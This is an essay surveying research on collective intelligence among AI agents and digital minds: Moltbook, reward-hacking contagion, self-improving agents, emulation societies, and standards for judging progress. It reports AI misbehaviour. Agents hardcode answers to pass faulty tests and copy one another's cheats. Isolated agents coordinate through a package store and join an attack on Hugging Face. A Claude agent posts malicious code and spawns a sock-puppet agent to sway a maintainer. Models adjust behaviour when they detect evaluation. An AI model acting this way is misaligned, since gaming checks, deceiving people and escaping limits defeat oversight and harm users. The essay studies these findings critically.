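Societies of AI agents differ from human societies in ways that limit the comparison. Anthropic points out that agents can work for longer than people and take in large amounts of information at once, but also make things up and exploit flaws in how people grade them. An agent that posts nonsense usually loses nothing. Many agents are copies of a few models, and people set them up and choose what they work on. If a population of agents fails at something, a society that includes people might still succeed.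 The experiments are more useful for showing how a particular process works, such as how a mistake spreads through a shared record, than for predicting whether such a society would succeed.

### Two million agents on one website

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, set a strict criterion for collective intelligence:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i achieves alone on task x, g is what the group achieves, and I is the way its members interact. The group has to beat its best member, not just its average one. Woolley's factor *c* did not require this. The formula also shows why adding members may not help if they don't interact, as when a million agents never read one another's work.

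Li and colleagues applied the criterion to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than two million members when they tested it. The agents browse, post and comment without assigned roles or a common task. The researchers added "probing agents", which looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers. The other agents were free to discuss each problem or ignore it.

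The hardest problems were 2,158 academic questions from a collection called Humanity's Last Exam. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Many Moltbook agents ran on these two models. Moltbook discussions reached the right answer to three questions, or 0.14%.

That figure is weak evidence about reasoning, because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Only 35 questions received any. The discussions got three of those right, while the two models working alone got five and seven, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting question. When the researchers removed explicit answers and gave the discussions to nine models as hints, three models did better, one did the same and five did worse.

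Two easier tasks helped locate the problem. In one, the probing agents spread the facts needed for a simple calculation across several comments. A post might ask how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while one comment gave her games per year and another her points per game. Other agents ignored 93 of these 103 posts, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted an answer were right. In the other task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such posts, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the rest continued the count correctly.

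Li and colleagues conclude that the agents' main limitation is how rarely and shallowly they interact. The results support this for Moltbook, but the agents had no particular reason to answer the exam questions, and a person who posted such questions on a large social network might be ignored too. The test shows that size alone does not produce collective intelligence, but it does not show what a large population could do if its members had a reason to work together.

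### Discussions that are really broadcasts

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the shape of Moltbook's network. A higher-order interaction is one in which three or more members influence each other together. If Anna hears a proposal from Ben on Monday and from Carla on Tuesday, those are two separate pairwise interactions. If all three meet, Anna also sees Ben and Carla agree with each other, which may persuade her when neither could have alone.

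This can create a tipping point. Let ρ be the share of members who have adopted some new practice. Without the corrections that Lu and colleagues add for AI agents, its growth follows

dρ/dt = −μρ + (1 − ρ)(β₁ρ + β₂ρ²)

The μ term describes members who give the practice up, β₁ is the influence of one adopter, and β₂ is the influence of two together. When 10% of members have adopted the practice, two members picked at random are both adopters only 1% of the time, compared with 25% of the time when half have adopted it. Group influence is therefore very weak at first and becomes strong as the practice spreads.

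Most of the Moltbook threads that Lu and colleagues analyzed had at least three participants, but a few very active agents dominated them. The researchers call this "topological collapse", where one agent broadcasts to an audience in what looks like a group discussion. They also scored how equal the members of each group were, with 1 for complete equality. Moltbook scored 0.41, the discussion site Reddit 0.52, and people meeting face to face at a conference 0.69. The researchers estimate that group influence is about half as strong on Moltbook as it was at the conference.

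The score is an indirect measure, because it compares how many threads each participant joins across the whole site, not who answers whom. Three equally active agents that ignored each other would score a perfect 1. Li and colleagues' finding that threads across Moltbook rarely went beyond a single round of replies is more direct evidence. It is also unclear how many accounts were independent. Lu and colleagues flagged two-thirds of them as probable puppets, based on signs such as posting several times within a few seconds.

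To test whether structure alone could matter, the researchers ran 1,040 simulations with 100 very simple agents. Agents that met in pairs had a 5% chance of copying a practice from a partner who had adopted it. Agents that met in threes copied it only if both of the others had adopted it. When 5% of the agents started as adopters, adoption ended at about 91% in pairs and under 2% in threes. When 15% started as adopters, it reached 97% in threes. The tipping point was about 10% initial adopters for groups of three and 15% for groups of five.

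These results are in tension with the researchers' advice to replace broadcasting with group discussion, because pairs spread the practice when far fewer members started with it. The difference also comes largely from the copying rules, which the researchers chose. They acknowledge that they measured how a norm spreads, not how well agents solve problems. A tipping point would protect a society from a bad idea held by a few members, but it would also keep the society from taking up a good one.

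### How cheating spreads through a shared record

AI agents can need much less persuasion than the simulated ones. Vaid (2026) found this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent had to write a program that would face several tests, one of which demanded a wrong answer, as if a test for an adding program required 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. An agent could also cheat by making its program return the wrong answer in that one case, which the instructions forbade.

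When Vaid had agents work alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was often enough to lead agents to cheat, and it raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%.

Agents also cheated without an example. In new teams whose file was still empty, 33% did. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence in the instructions, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

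Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% did so when a note told them that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

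Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds in the networks without warnings, but stayed at 12% when 64 planted honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

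A society that learns from its own record faces a version of this problem. In these experiments, the record contained both a method and a verdict on it, and many agents adopted the method even when the verdict was negative, so it is important to check work properly before it enters the record. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats helps. But deletion would also discard failures that agents can learn from. The coordinator of the Riemann campaign, for example, learned a great deal from 106 failed ideas.

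Replacing the members may be safer than erasing the record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

### When open populations work together

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a site that, like Moltbook, is open to anyone's agents. The agents work on unsolved mathematical problems, each of which has a program that scores solutions, a public ranking and a forum. Between March and May 2026, agents set new records on 11 problems. Some of the gains were tiny, such as an improvement in the seventh decimal place, but one was large.

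One problem the agents worked on was the kissing number, which is the most equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions nobody knows, and the best arrangement known before this work had 593. One group of agents found a promising arrangement of 594 balls that still overlapped slightly. An agent called KawaiiCorgi took it over and shrank the overlaps until it noticed that many of the values describing the arrangement were almost whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exact solution. The researchers then had agents extend the method, which raised the count to 604.

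The agents built on each other's results, but the people who ran the site repeatedly had to improve the scoring programs. For the kissing number, ordinary computer arithmetic was too imprecise to tell a valid arrangement from an invalid one, so they raised the precision to 80 digits. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a similar platform for computer-checked proofs and leaves open how its agents could pass on lessons as well as results.

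Agents have also organized themselves when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during security tests turned a store of software packages into a message board. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun et al., 2026) reports that about 1,200 took part. One agent issued hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters to find others willing to fail their own tasks to gather information for the group. Hundreds of agents then joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The silence on Moltbook is therefore not typical of AI agents, which can coordinate closely when they share a goal, whether good or bad.

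### A team that revises its own method

Pappu and colleagues' own experiment used only three agents, running on o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose older models because newer ones solve too many of the test problems alone. In the starting procedure, each agent answered, the agents debated for two rounds, and then they voted. After the agents tried a training problem, o3-mini read the transcript, looked for faults in how they worked together, and proposed a new procedure. If the agents solved that problem using the new procedure, the researchers tried it on five others. They kept ten procedures from 15 training problems.

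One of these came from DeepSeek's work, which sometimes found cases that the others had missed but also contained mistakes. Under the new procedure, the other two members check DeepSeek's disputed steps without it. This was deliberate revision, because the team changed its method after a member found a fault in that method.

The team then faced five sets of new problems in mathematics and physics:

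| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 48.8% |
| Three copies of o3-mini, using the team's procedures | 56.0% |
| o3-mini alone, playing every role with about as much computing | 58.7% |
| A perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| The team | 66.7% |

The team meets Li and colleagues' criterion, since it beats its best member by a wide margin. It even beats a perfect judge who picks a right answer whenever any member has one. On one problem, all three members began with wrong answers. Then o3-mini supplied the main idea, DeepSeek corrected its counting, and Claude checked the result. These members had different strengths to combine, unlike the voices in a single model's chain of thought.

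The comparison with the perfect judge slightly favors the team, because the team ran all ten procedures on every problem while the judge chose from only three answers. The single model with equal computing is a fairer comparison, and the team still beat it by eight points. A second team, which worked on questions of knowledge and logic, beat its equal-computing single model by less than one point. This team produced at least one correct solution to 88% of the questions but chose a correct one only 73% of the time. Across eight sets of problems, teams tended to gain most where other models could easily tell a good argument from a bad one.

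The researchers froze the procedures before the final tests, so the experiment measured one round of improvement and doesn't show whether a second would have gained as much.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other experiments ran for many rounds. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which starts with one coding agent and lets it rewrite the software around its AI model, such as its tools and instructions, but not the model. The system tests each new version and keeps it in an archive, from which later versions can branch. But each branch learns only from its own history.

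In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), Weng, Antoniades and colleagues had agents pool their experience. Working in groups of two, the agents saw each other's code changes, failed attempts and results before they rewrote themselves. Their score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 71.0%. The same number of agents in isolated branches reached 56.7%. The best agent from the pooled groups had eight of the nine most useful tools the researchers identified, while the best isolated agent had five. The other four tools had appeared in separate branches and never reached that isolated agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also reports better results when agents compare several attempts at the same task before changing their code.

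The researchers switched to a stronger model for the last third of the run, so self-improvement accounts for only part of the rise from 20.0%. They made the same switch for the isolated agents, so the stronger model doesn't explain the advantage of sharing.

These agents improved themselves by a fixed procedure. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents could also edit the procedure, which is close to Engelbart's C-level work. They added a lasting memory and ways to track which changes had helped. The procedures they developed while reviewing papers and training robots also produced better agents for grading solutions to mathematics competition problems. So an improvement in how agents improve can carry over to a different kind of work, as Engelbart hoped. However, the researchers say they have not shown that improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit, because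 the model and the tests stayed fixed.

A percentage score could never show unlimited improvement anyway. Suppose V₀ is an agent's starting score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ηₜ is what it gains in round t. Then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that initially scores 20% on a test can gain at most 80 percentage points, so its successive gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The curve would flatten whether the agent could find no more ways to improve or had already solved every problem on the test. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) use this limit in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* to argue that gains level off as long as the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes. They assume that the model imposes a final ceiling, but new tools might still enlarge the set of changes without any change to the model. They propose to test this by keeping the model fixed and adding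 tools one at a time, but they have not run the experiment.

They also argue that adding agents does not raise the limit on a group's performance, because picking the best of many answers can do no better than the best agent. That is true if the group only picks among answers, but the team of agents in Pappu and colleagues' study did better than its best member by repairing its members' answers.

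*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that most self-modifying systems use test scores to decide which changes to keep. This makes Vaid's faulty tests more worrying. In those experiments a cheat affected only one answer, but a self-modifying agent could write the habit of cheating into its own code, and that change would stay in the archive because it scored well.

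### The models or the structure?

Changing a group's members while keeping everything else the same can help show why the group fails. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, while most agents running on OpenAI's models copied the cheat. So part of the problem lies in particular models, and better training might remove that part. But a study that Vaid cites found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so we can't rely much on one model's honesty on one task.

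Lu and colleagues put 22 models through the same kinds of discussion and concluded that structure matters more than the model, because groups arranged in the same way got nearly the same equality score whichever model they used. But those scores had to be similar, since the researchers decided who met whom. The agents' behavior in the discussions differed enormously between models. Almost none of the agents running on GLM-5 adopted the proposed norm, while almost all of those running on GPT-5.4 did.

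The silence on Moltbook seems to come more from the site's structure than from the agents' lack of ability. The few agents that tried the simple sums nearly always got them right, and agents on EinsteinArena, who had a common problem and a trusted score, built on each other's work within weeks. But the two populations had different owners and purposes, so a firm answer would require the same agents to work on both sites. Difficulty in recognizing a good argument probably comes from both ability and structure, because it depends on the judge's ability and on whether the subject offers a clear way to check.

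The faulty test in Vaid's experiments was a flaw in the rules, which counted passing the visible tests as success, rather than in the agents or their network. A population of agents as honest as Claude Opus 5.5 was in that experiment would report such a test, but someone with the authority to change the rule would still have to read the report.

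## What would digital minds change, and what limits would remain?

The agents in those experiments are software, but people own them and choose their work. Several writers have described a society in which most members are software. Some write about AI systems, and others about emulations, programs that would each imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Nobody has made a human emulation, but many copies of AI models already run. Most of the arguments apply to both, because they depend only on an operator's ability to copy, pause, edit or speed up a program.

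### Three ways to be superintelligent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

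EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the term as a group that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many general fields. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, but that they would differ in what they could do straight away. A collective is best at tasks that split into parts. Ten people searching separately for one fact online would find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time.

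The guide suggests that a fast mind could therefore do anything a comparable collective could. It considers one exception, that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that a fast mind could try different approaches in turn. That reply is weaker when the task is to find faults in one's own thinking, because a single mind has to suspect its present approach before it tries another, and it judges them all by the same standards. A colleague who already works differently can try another approach without first suspecting the original one.

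### Testing a reform on copies

A committee of digital minds could test a new rule far more cleanly than the STOC committee could, by trying it on copies first. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how experimenters could do this for education by teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, testing them all, and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Experimenters could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to improve them.

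Suppose digital reviewers want to know whether they would judge papers better without seeing the authors' names. They save their state and start two sets of copies from it. Both sets read the same papers, some with known errors, but only one set sees the names. In a trial with people, the experimenter needs many participants because people differ to begin with. The two sets of copies start out identical, so any difference in their results comes from seeing the names or from chance during the run.

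Testing the rule on a million copies of one reviewer would give a precise estimate of how it affects that reviewer, but the result might not apply to anyone else. Shulman notes that some improvements would depend on the quirks of the mind tested. A society would therefore need to test the rule on minds that differ from one another.

Copies also can't replace every kind of trial. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, points out that nobody can simulate an economy or a society precisely enough to skip the real experiment. The reviewers can learn overnight whether they catch more planted errors, but not whether researchers will respond by writing better papers.

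### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman's main argument is that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Heylighen's superorganism, by contrast, includes all of humanity. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman guesses this would multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour.

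Most people would refuse to work on those terms, but not everyone would need to agree. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

Deleting each copy after a brief run would also solve a problem of trust. Copies start with the same values, which their operators can test exhaustively, and they would have no time to develop different ones. Any number of them could then work together without contracts or courts.

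Restarting digital minds from the same saved state would make it harder for the group to correct itself. If a safety inspectorate restarted its staff this way every morning, any mistaken belief in the saved state about which bridges are safe would return each day. An inspector who began to doubt that belief in the afternoon would be gone by evening. The doubt might survive in a written report, but colleagues who read the report wouldn't have had the experiences that prompted it. The inspectorate could still revise its method by changing the saved state, but only whoever controls that state could do so.

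### Sharing skills and merging minds

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider members who join their minds directly. Surgeons have sometimes cut the bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres between the two halves of a patient's brain, and each half then behaves in some ways like a separate mind. Sotala and Valpola reason that enough connections between two brains might, conversely, make them act as one mind. The technology was far off in 2012. They estimate that merging would take millions of connections, and the implant they cite had 96 electrodes. Between two emulations on one computer, though, adding a connection would be a programming problem.

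One proposed example is an economist who merges with a physicist. Some pattern in economics may resemble one in physics, but only someone who knows both subjects deeply would see it. In conversation, neither would know which parts of their knowledge to explain, but once merged, they could notice the resemblance themselves. Merging would help with errors that arise because two specialists don't know each other's work. For example, finance and housing ministries with conflicting population forecasts could share a planner who remembered writing both plans.

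Merging comes in degrees. Two minds could become one, with a single train of thought, or keep separate trains of thought that share a memory. One mind could also receive another's memories and keep thinking in its own way. AI systems can already do something similar. Genewein and colleagues explain that identical AI models can pool the adjustments each makes while learning, so that each learns from what the others have done.

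An agent that learns from another's record can be misled if the record leaves out why the other agent acted as it did. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong enough to bear it, and never writes this down. An AI that learns from the doctor's files will conclude that the drug works better than it does, and if it shares what it has learned, every other instance of the AI will conclude the same.

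Sotala and Valpola list reasons to refuse a merger. People may want to protect their own secrets and those of others. An enemy might send a deliberately flawed mind to join. Two communists might merge to promote their cause, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Even so, they think minds that merge could outcompete those that don't. At the extreme, the survivors would have traded or stolen almost everything that minds can share, and would differ only in their ultimate goals. They would still argue about those goals, but they would have the same factual beliefs, including any mistaken ones.

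### A chief executive who talks to everyone

Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of AI systems as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside more computing power, new kinds of algorithms, and AI that improves AI. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. On the collective route, no single system would need to be much more intelligent than a person.

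They describe two ways of organizing such a group. In a market, prices and auctions would coordinate systems that pursue their own aims, and the whole might work in ways that no member understood. In a centralized group, perhaps made up of copies of one system, a digital chief executive could talk to every employee. Human organizations need layers of management because nobody can listen to ten thousand people. Removing those layers would remove the garbling that Heylighen calls friction, but the group would also lose managers who might have noticed that an instruction made no sense.

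Human groups gain from working in parallel and from specialization, which combines people with different abilities. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI groups gain mostly from parallel work, since their "specialists" are often one model with different instructions. They leave open whether a group of identical models can achieve more than that. The mixed team of three models that revised its own procedures beat a single model playing all the roles, but the advantage was clear only in mathematics and physics.

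### Eighteen hours to the far side of the Earth

Central coordination also takes time. Light needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface, a delay people barely notice. An emulation running a million times faster than a brain would experience it as 18.5 hours, and would wait as long again for the reply. Bostrom considered such an emulation and, in a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), described it doing a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares the speed of light, as such a mind would perceive it, to that of a jetliner.

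| Distance | Time for light to arrive | Delay as a million-fold mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 300 kilometres | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |
| Far side of the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 18.5 hours |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |

A delay of 18.5 hours would not prevent cooperation, since scientists once managed with letters that took weeks. It would prevent the society from thinking as a single mind at that speed. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out the limits for "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets. He measured delay with the ratio

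S = L / (vt)

where L is the size of the system, v the speed of its signals, and t the time its parts need for one step. In a human brain S is about 1, so a signal crosses the brain in roughly one step. In "Zeus", an imaginary diamond-like computer somewhat larger than the Earth, S is about 40 billion. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down. For a mind a million times faster, the same reasoning gives 30 metres.

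His answer is a hierarchy in which small parts work quickly and stay synchronized, while larger groups of them exchange messages more slowly. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he adds that the universe might seem to move at a comfortable pace to a civilization built this way, but seem frozen to its individual members.

That would keep a large society together, but the level that could examine the whole society's reasoning would also be the slowest. If it deliberated at human speed for an hour, the society's fastest members would live through 114 years. By the time it identified a faulty method, they might have long since abandoned that method or built a great deal on it.

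Sandberg compares the hierarchy to the brain, where lower levels handle most behaviour and the conscious mind believes it initiated actions that began several hundred milliseconds earlier. He finds this encouraging because it means a mind can feel unified despite its delays. But it could make self-correction harder, because a governing level that mistook lower levels' decisions for its own would misunderstand how the society reasoned and look for faults in the wrong place.

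The members could choose to run more slowly to produce less heat. In the later post's example, a computer running at 3% of full speed produces a thousandth of the heat in each cubic metre. If it cools only through its surface, it can then be a thousand times wider and, by the post's formula, do about 30 million times as much computing in total. A society that wanted to solve the largest problems might therefore prefer to think slowly, unless it had to worry about faster rivals.

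Digital minds would still have to wait for experimental evidence, whatever hierarchy they were organized into. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a one-day laboratory experiment would seem to last more than 2,700 years. A society of such minds could overhaul its mathematics many times while waiting to learn whether its new chemistry worked.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose 101 judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, about 61 of them will usually choose the right answer, and chance seldom reduces that to 50 or fewer. The probability that the majority is right is

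P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

which is about 98%. The general result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Now replace the judges with 101 identical copies that always err together. Every vote is unanimous, and the verdict is right 60% of the time. A narrow majority of independent judges deserves more trust than the unanimous copies.

What counts is the number of independent lineages, meaning groups of copies that descend from different originals, and not the number of minds. If all the copies in a lineage vote alike and the lineages are equally large, the majority does this well:

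| Independent lineages | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 101 | 98% |

Real judges are only partly independent. Suppose the 101 judges all follow the same textbook on half of the questions, and it is right 60% of the time. On the rest they judge independently. Their majority vote is then right about 79% of the time. A million judges with the same textbook would reach only 80%, so at that point a second textbook would help more than adding any number of judges.

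The calculation depends on how accurate each judge is. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent judges is right about 2% of the time, so independence makes a common misconception worse. Copies catch one another's slips, as the referees in the Riemann campaign did, but they are poor at catching mistakes they are all disposed to make.

This is the drawback of the easy coordination that Shulman describes. Copies with the same memories and values can trust each other and divide up work without argument, but for the same reasons their agreement is hardly evidence of anything. Competition would push a society towards relying on such copies. Sotala and Valpola imagine that the best worker in a profession is a tenth of a percent better than the next best and is willing to be copied without limit. Every employer might then hire copies of that worker. If the profession is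 judging, each judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 60.06%, while the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 60.06%. No employer has made a mistake, since each now has a slightly better judge.

### Keeping some minds different

A society could deliberately keep several lineages, even if some were less productive. Shulman describes a design for catching cheating that could be adapted to catch shared mistakes. In it, two states distrust each other, and each is governed by copies of a different emulation. To enforce a treaty, they form inspection teams with a copy from each side. All the members see the same sensor data, and each has a separate way to warn the world. Their messages must be short and public, so nobody can hide a code in them. Afterwards the inspectors return to an earlier saved state, so a country can admit them without giving away its secrets. A team like this could also review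 a proposed reform, because one lineage may notice an assumption that the other never questions.

The timing of communication also matters. Reviewers can work separately, as the Riemann referees did. Unlike people, digital minds can also get a fresh opinion after a discussion has drawn everyone to one view, by starting a copy saved before the discussion. The copy will have its original's blind spots, but not those the group developed during the discussion. Signal delay may help too, since a cluster on the far side of the planet has 18.5 subjective hours to think before it learns what the others have concluded.

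Members who see a fault also need some power to act on it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference found a bug that let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but some agents denounced it, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions.

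How much diversity a society needs depends on how good its members are. If each judge is right 60% of the time, five independent lineages raise accuracy by only eight points, while three are enough to reach 97% if each judge is right 90% of the time. But minds of different origin may still make the same mistakes. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so models from five companies may improve accuracy less than five independent judges would.

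Someone would also have to protect the weaker lineages from the market. Shulman thinks superorganisms could create a world authority strong enough to restrain competition, with as many as one official for every resident. He warns that it could impose permanent totalitarianism as easily as it could uphold a liberal constitution. If its officials were all copies of one mind, the authority would also lack the diversity of views it was meant to protect in everyone else.

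## How would a society know that its thinking had improved, and who would decide?

An authority that protected several lineages of minds would also have to judge between them. If one lineage proposed a new way of reaching conclusions, someone would have to decide whether it was better than the old way, and by what standard. Such judgments are much easier in some subjects than in others.

### Subjects with a score and subjects without one

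Forecasts, proofs and engineering can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion of the method that produced them. Two groups that distrust each other's methods can still compare the accuracy of their forecasts, because each predicted event either happens or doesn't. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. People choose what to score and how, but they can still get a result they don't want.

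Values and philosophy have no such check. Nobody can look up whether a copied mind should have a vote, or what humanity should do with other planets. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what makes an action right, and they still don't agree on what would settle it.

Most public decisions involve both measuring effects and judging how much they matter. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its traffic lights, and the average journey becomes two minutes shorter while one more pedestrian dies each year. The city can measure both effects, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how people weigh time against a life. A society could become much better at measuring effects without getting any better at weighing them, and it might mistake better measurement for progress in general.

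### Rebuilding a ship at sea

Without a score, a society has to judge new standards by the ones it already has. If those are bad, it may approve a worse standard or reject a better one. In the 1930s the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, without a dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

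In 1955, Nelson Goodman described how this replacement might work, and John Rawls later applied the method to justice and named it "reflective equilibrium". People compare their general rules with their judgments about particular cases. When the two conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep, and they continue until their rules and judgments agree. For example, someone may believe that people must always keep their promises and that a doctor should miss a promised lunch to save a stranger's life. Most people would then allow exceptions to the rule. Pettit's straw vote is a similar procedure for a committee.

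Rules and judgments can fit together well and still be wrong. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that some people would still accept the gambler's fallacy after careful reflection. These people's rules and judgments would agree perfectly. They might eventually learn from losing money at a roulette table, but a society with a mistaken idea of justice may never get such clear evidence of its mistake.

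In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani makes the revision of standards central to his account of mind. Building on Kant and Hegel, he argues that full thought is possible only in a community whose members ask one another for reasons. Someone who says it is raining takes on other commitments, such as that the street is getting wet, and listeners can hold the speaker to them. The norms of reasoning exist because people apply them to one another in this way, and people can challenge and change them through the same practice. Negarestani holds that intelligence develops by working out what its thinking depends on and then remaking those conditions.

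Pettit's committee makes its beliefs consistent, while Negarestani's community can also change what counts as a good reason. But the community still needs a way to tell a good change from a bad one.

A society can't improve its standards by judging them against themselves if that test can never reveal a fault. A sect whose only rule is to believe a book that says it contains no errors will always pass its own test. Doctors in the 1830s, by contrast, already agreed that a treatment should help people recover, but they relied on their experience to judge whether bleeding helped patients with pneumonia. The Paris doctor Pierre Louis counted the outcomes of patients bled early and late in the illness, and found much less benefit than his colleagues expected. He could therefore use their own standard to show that they had been judging badly.

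So the circle need not be vicious, but it doesn't guarantee progress either. Suppose each generation reverses a different 1% of the society's original judgments, and is comfortable doing so because it keeps nearly everything it inherited. After seventy generations, the society will have rejected 70% of its original judgments. Each generation will think it improved on the last, whether the society is growing wiser or slowly going wrong.

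A change is more likely to be an improvement if reformers can explain it to people who hold the old standard by pointing to a mistake those people can recognize. We can't try this on our ancestors, but digital minds could run a copy saved before the reform and explain the reform to it. Even then, a persuasive enough speaker might talk the copy into an error.

### Improvements that exist only in the score

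Even when a society can score its thinking, the score can rise without any real improvement. Suppose the society tries a thousand reforms that have no effect, and its measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring reform will typically look about three points better than the old method. With a million such reforms, the best will typically look nearly five points better. A society that could test reforms very quickly would therefore need to be especially careful to retest the winner on new cases.

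A second test won't help if a system has learned to raise the score without doing what people wanted, because new graders with the same tastes as the first would like the same answers. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, warned about such gaming in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarizes the argument that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made there. They argued that this training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

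Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent had faked agreement between apparently independent people, which a society often treats as a sign that something is right.

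AI systems can also recognize when they are being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano as saying that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. A good result may then show only how a system behaves when it recognizes a test.

In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that better graders should work for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion. People would then be relying on the judgment of AI systems to learn whether that judgment is reliable.

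### Settling values before it is too late to change them

A society could also stop questioning its values too early, which the philosopher MacAskill calls "value lock-in". Prospect magazine describes his comparison of society to molten glass, which rival moral views are still competing to shape but which may at some point harden for good. If a European empire had permanently fixed its values in 1700, they would probably have included acceptance of slavery.

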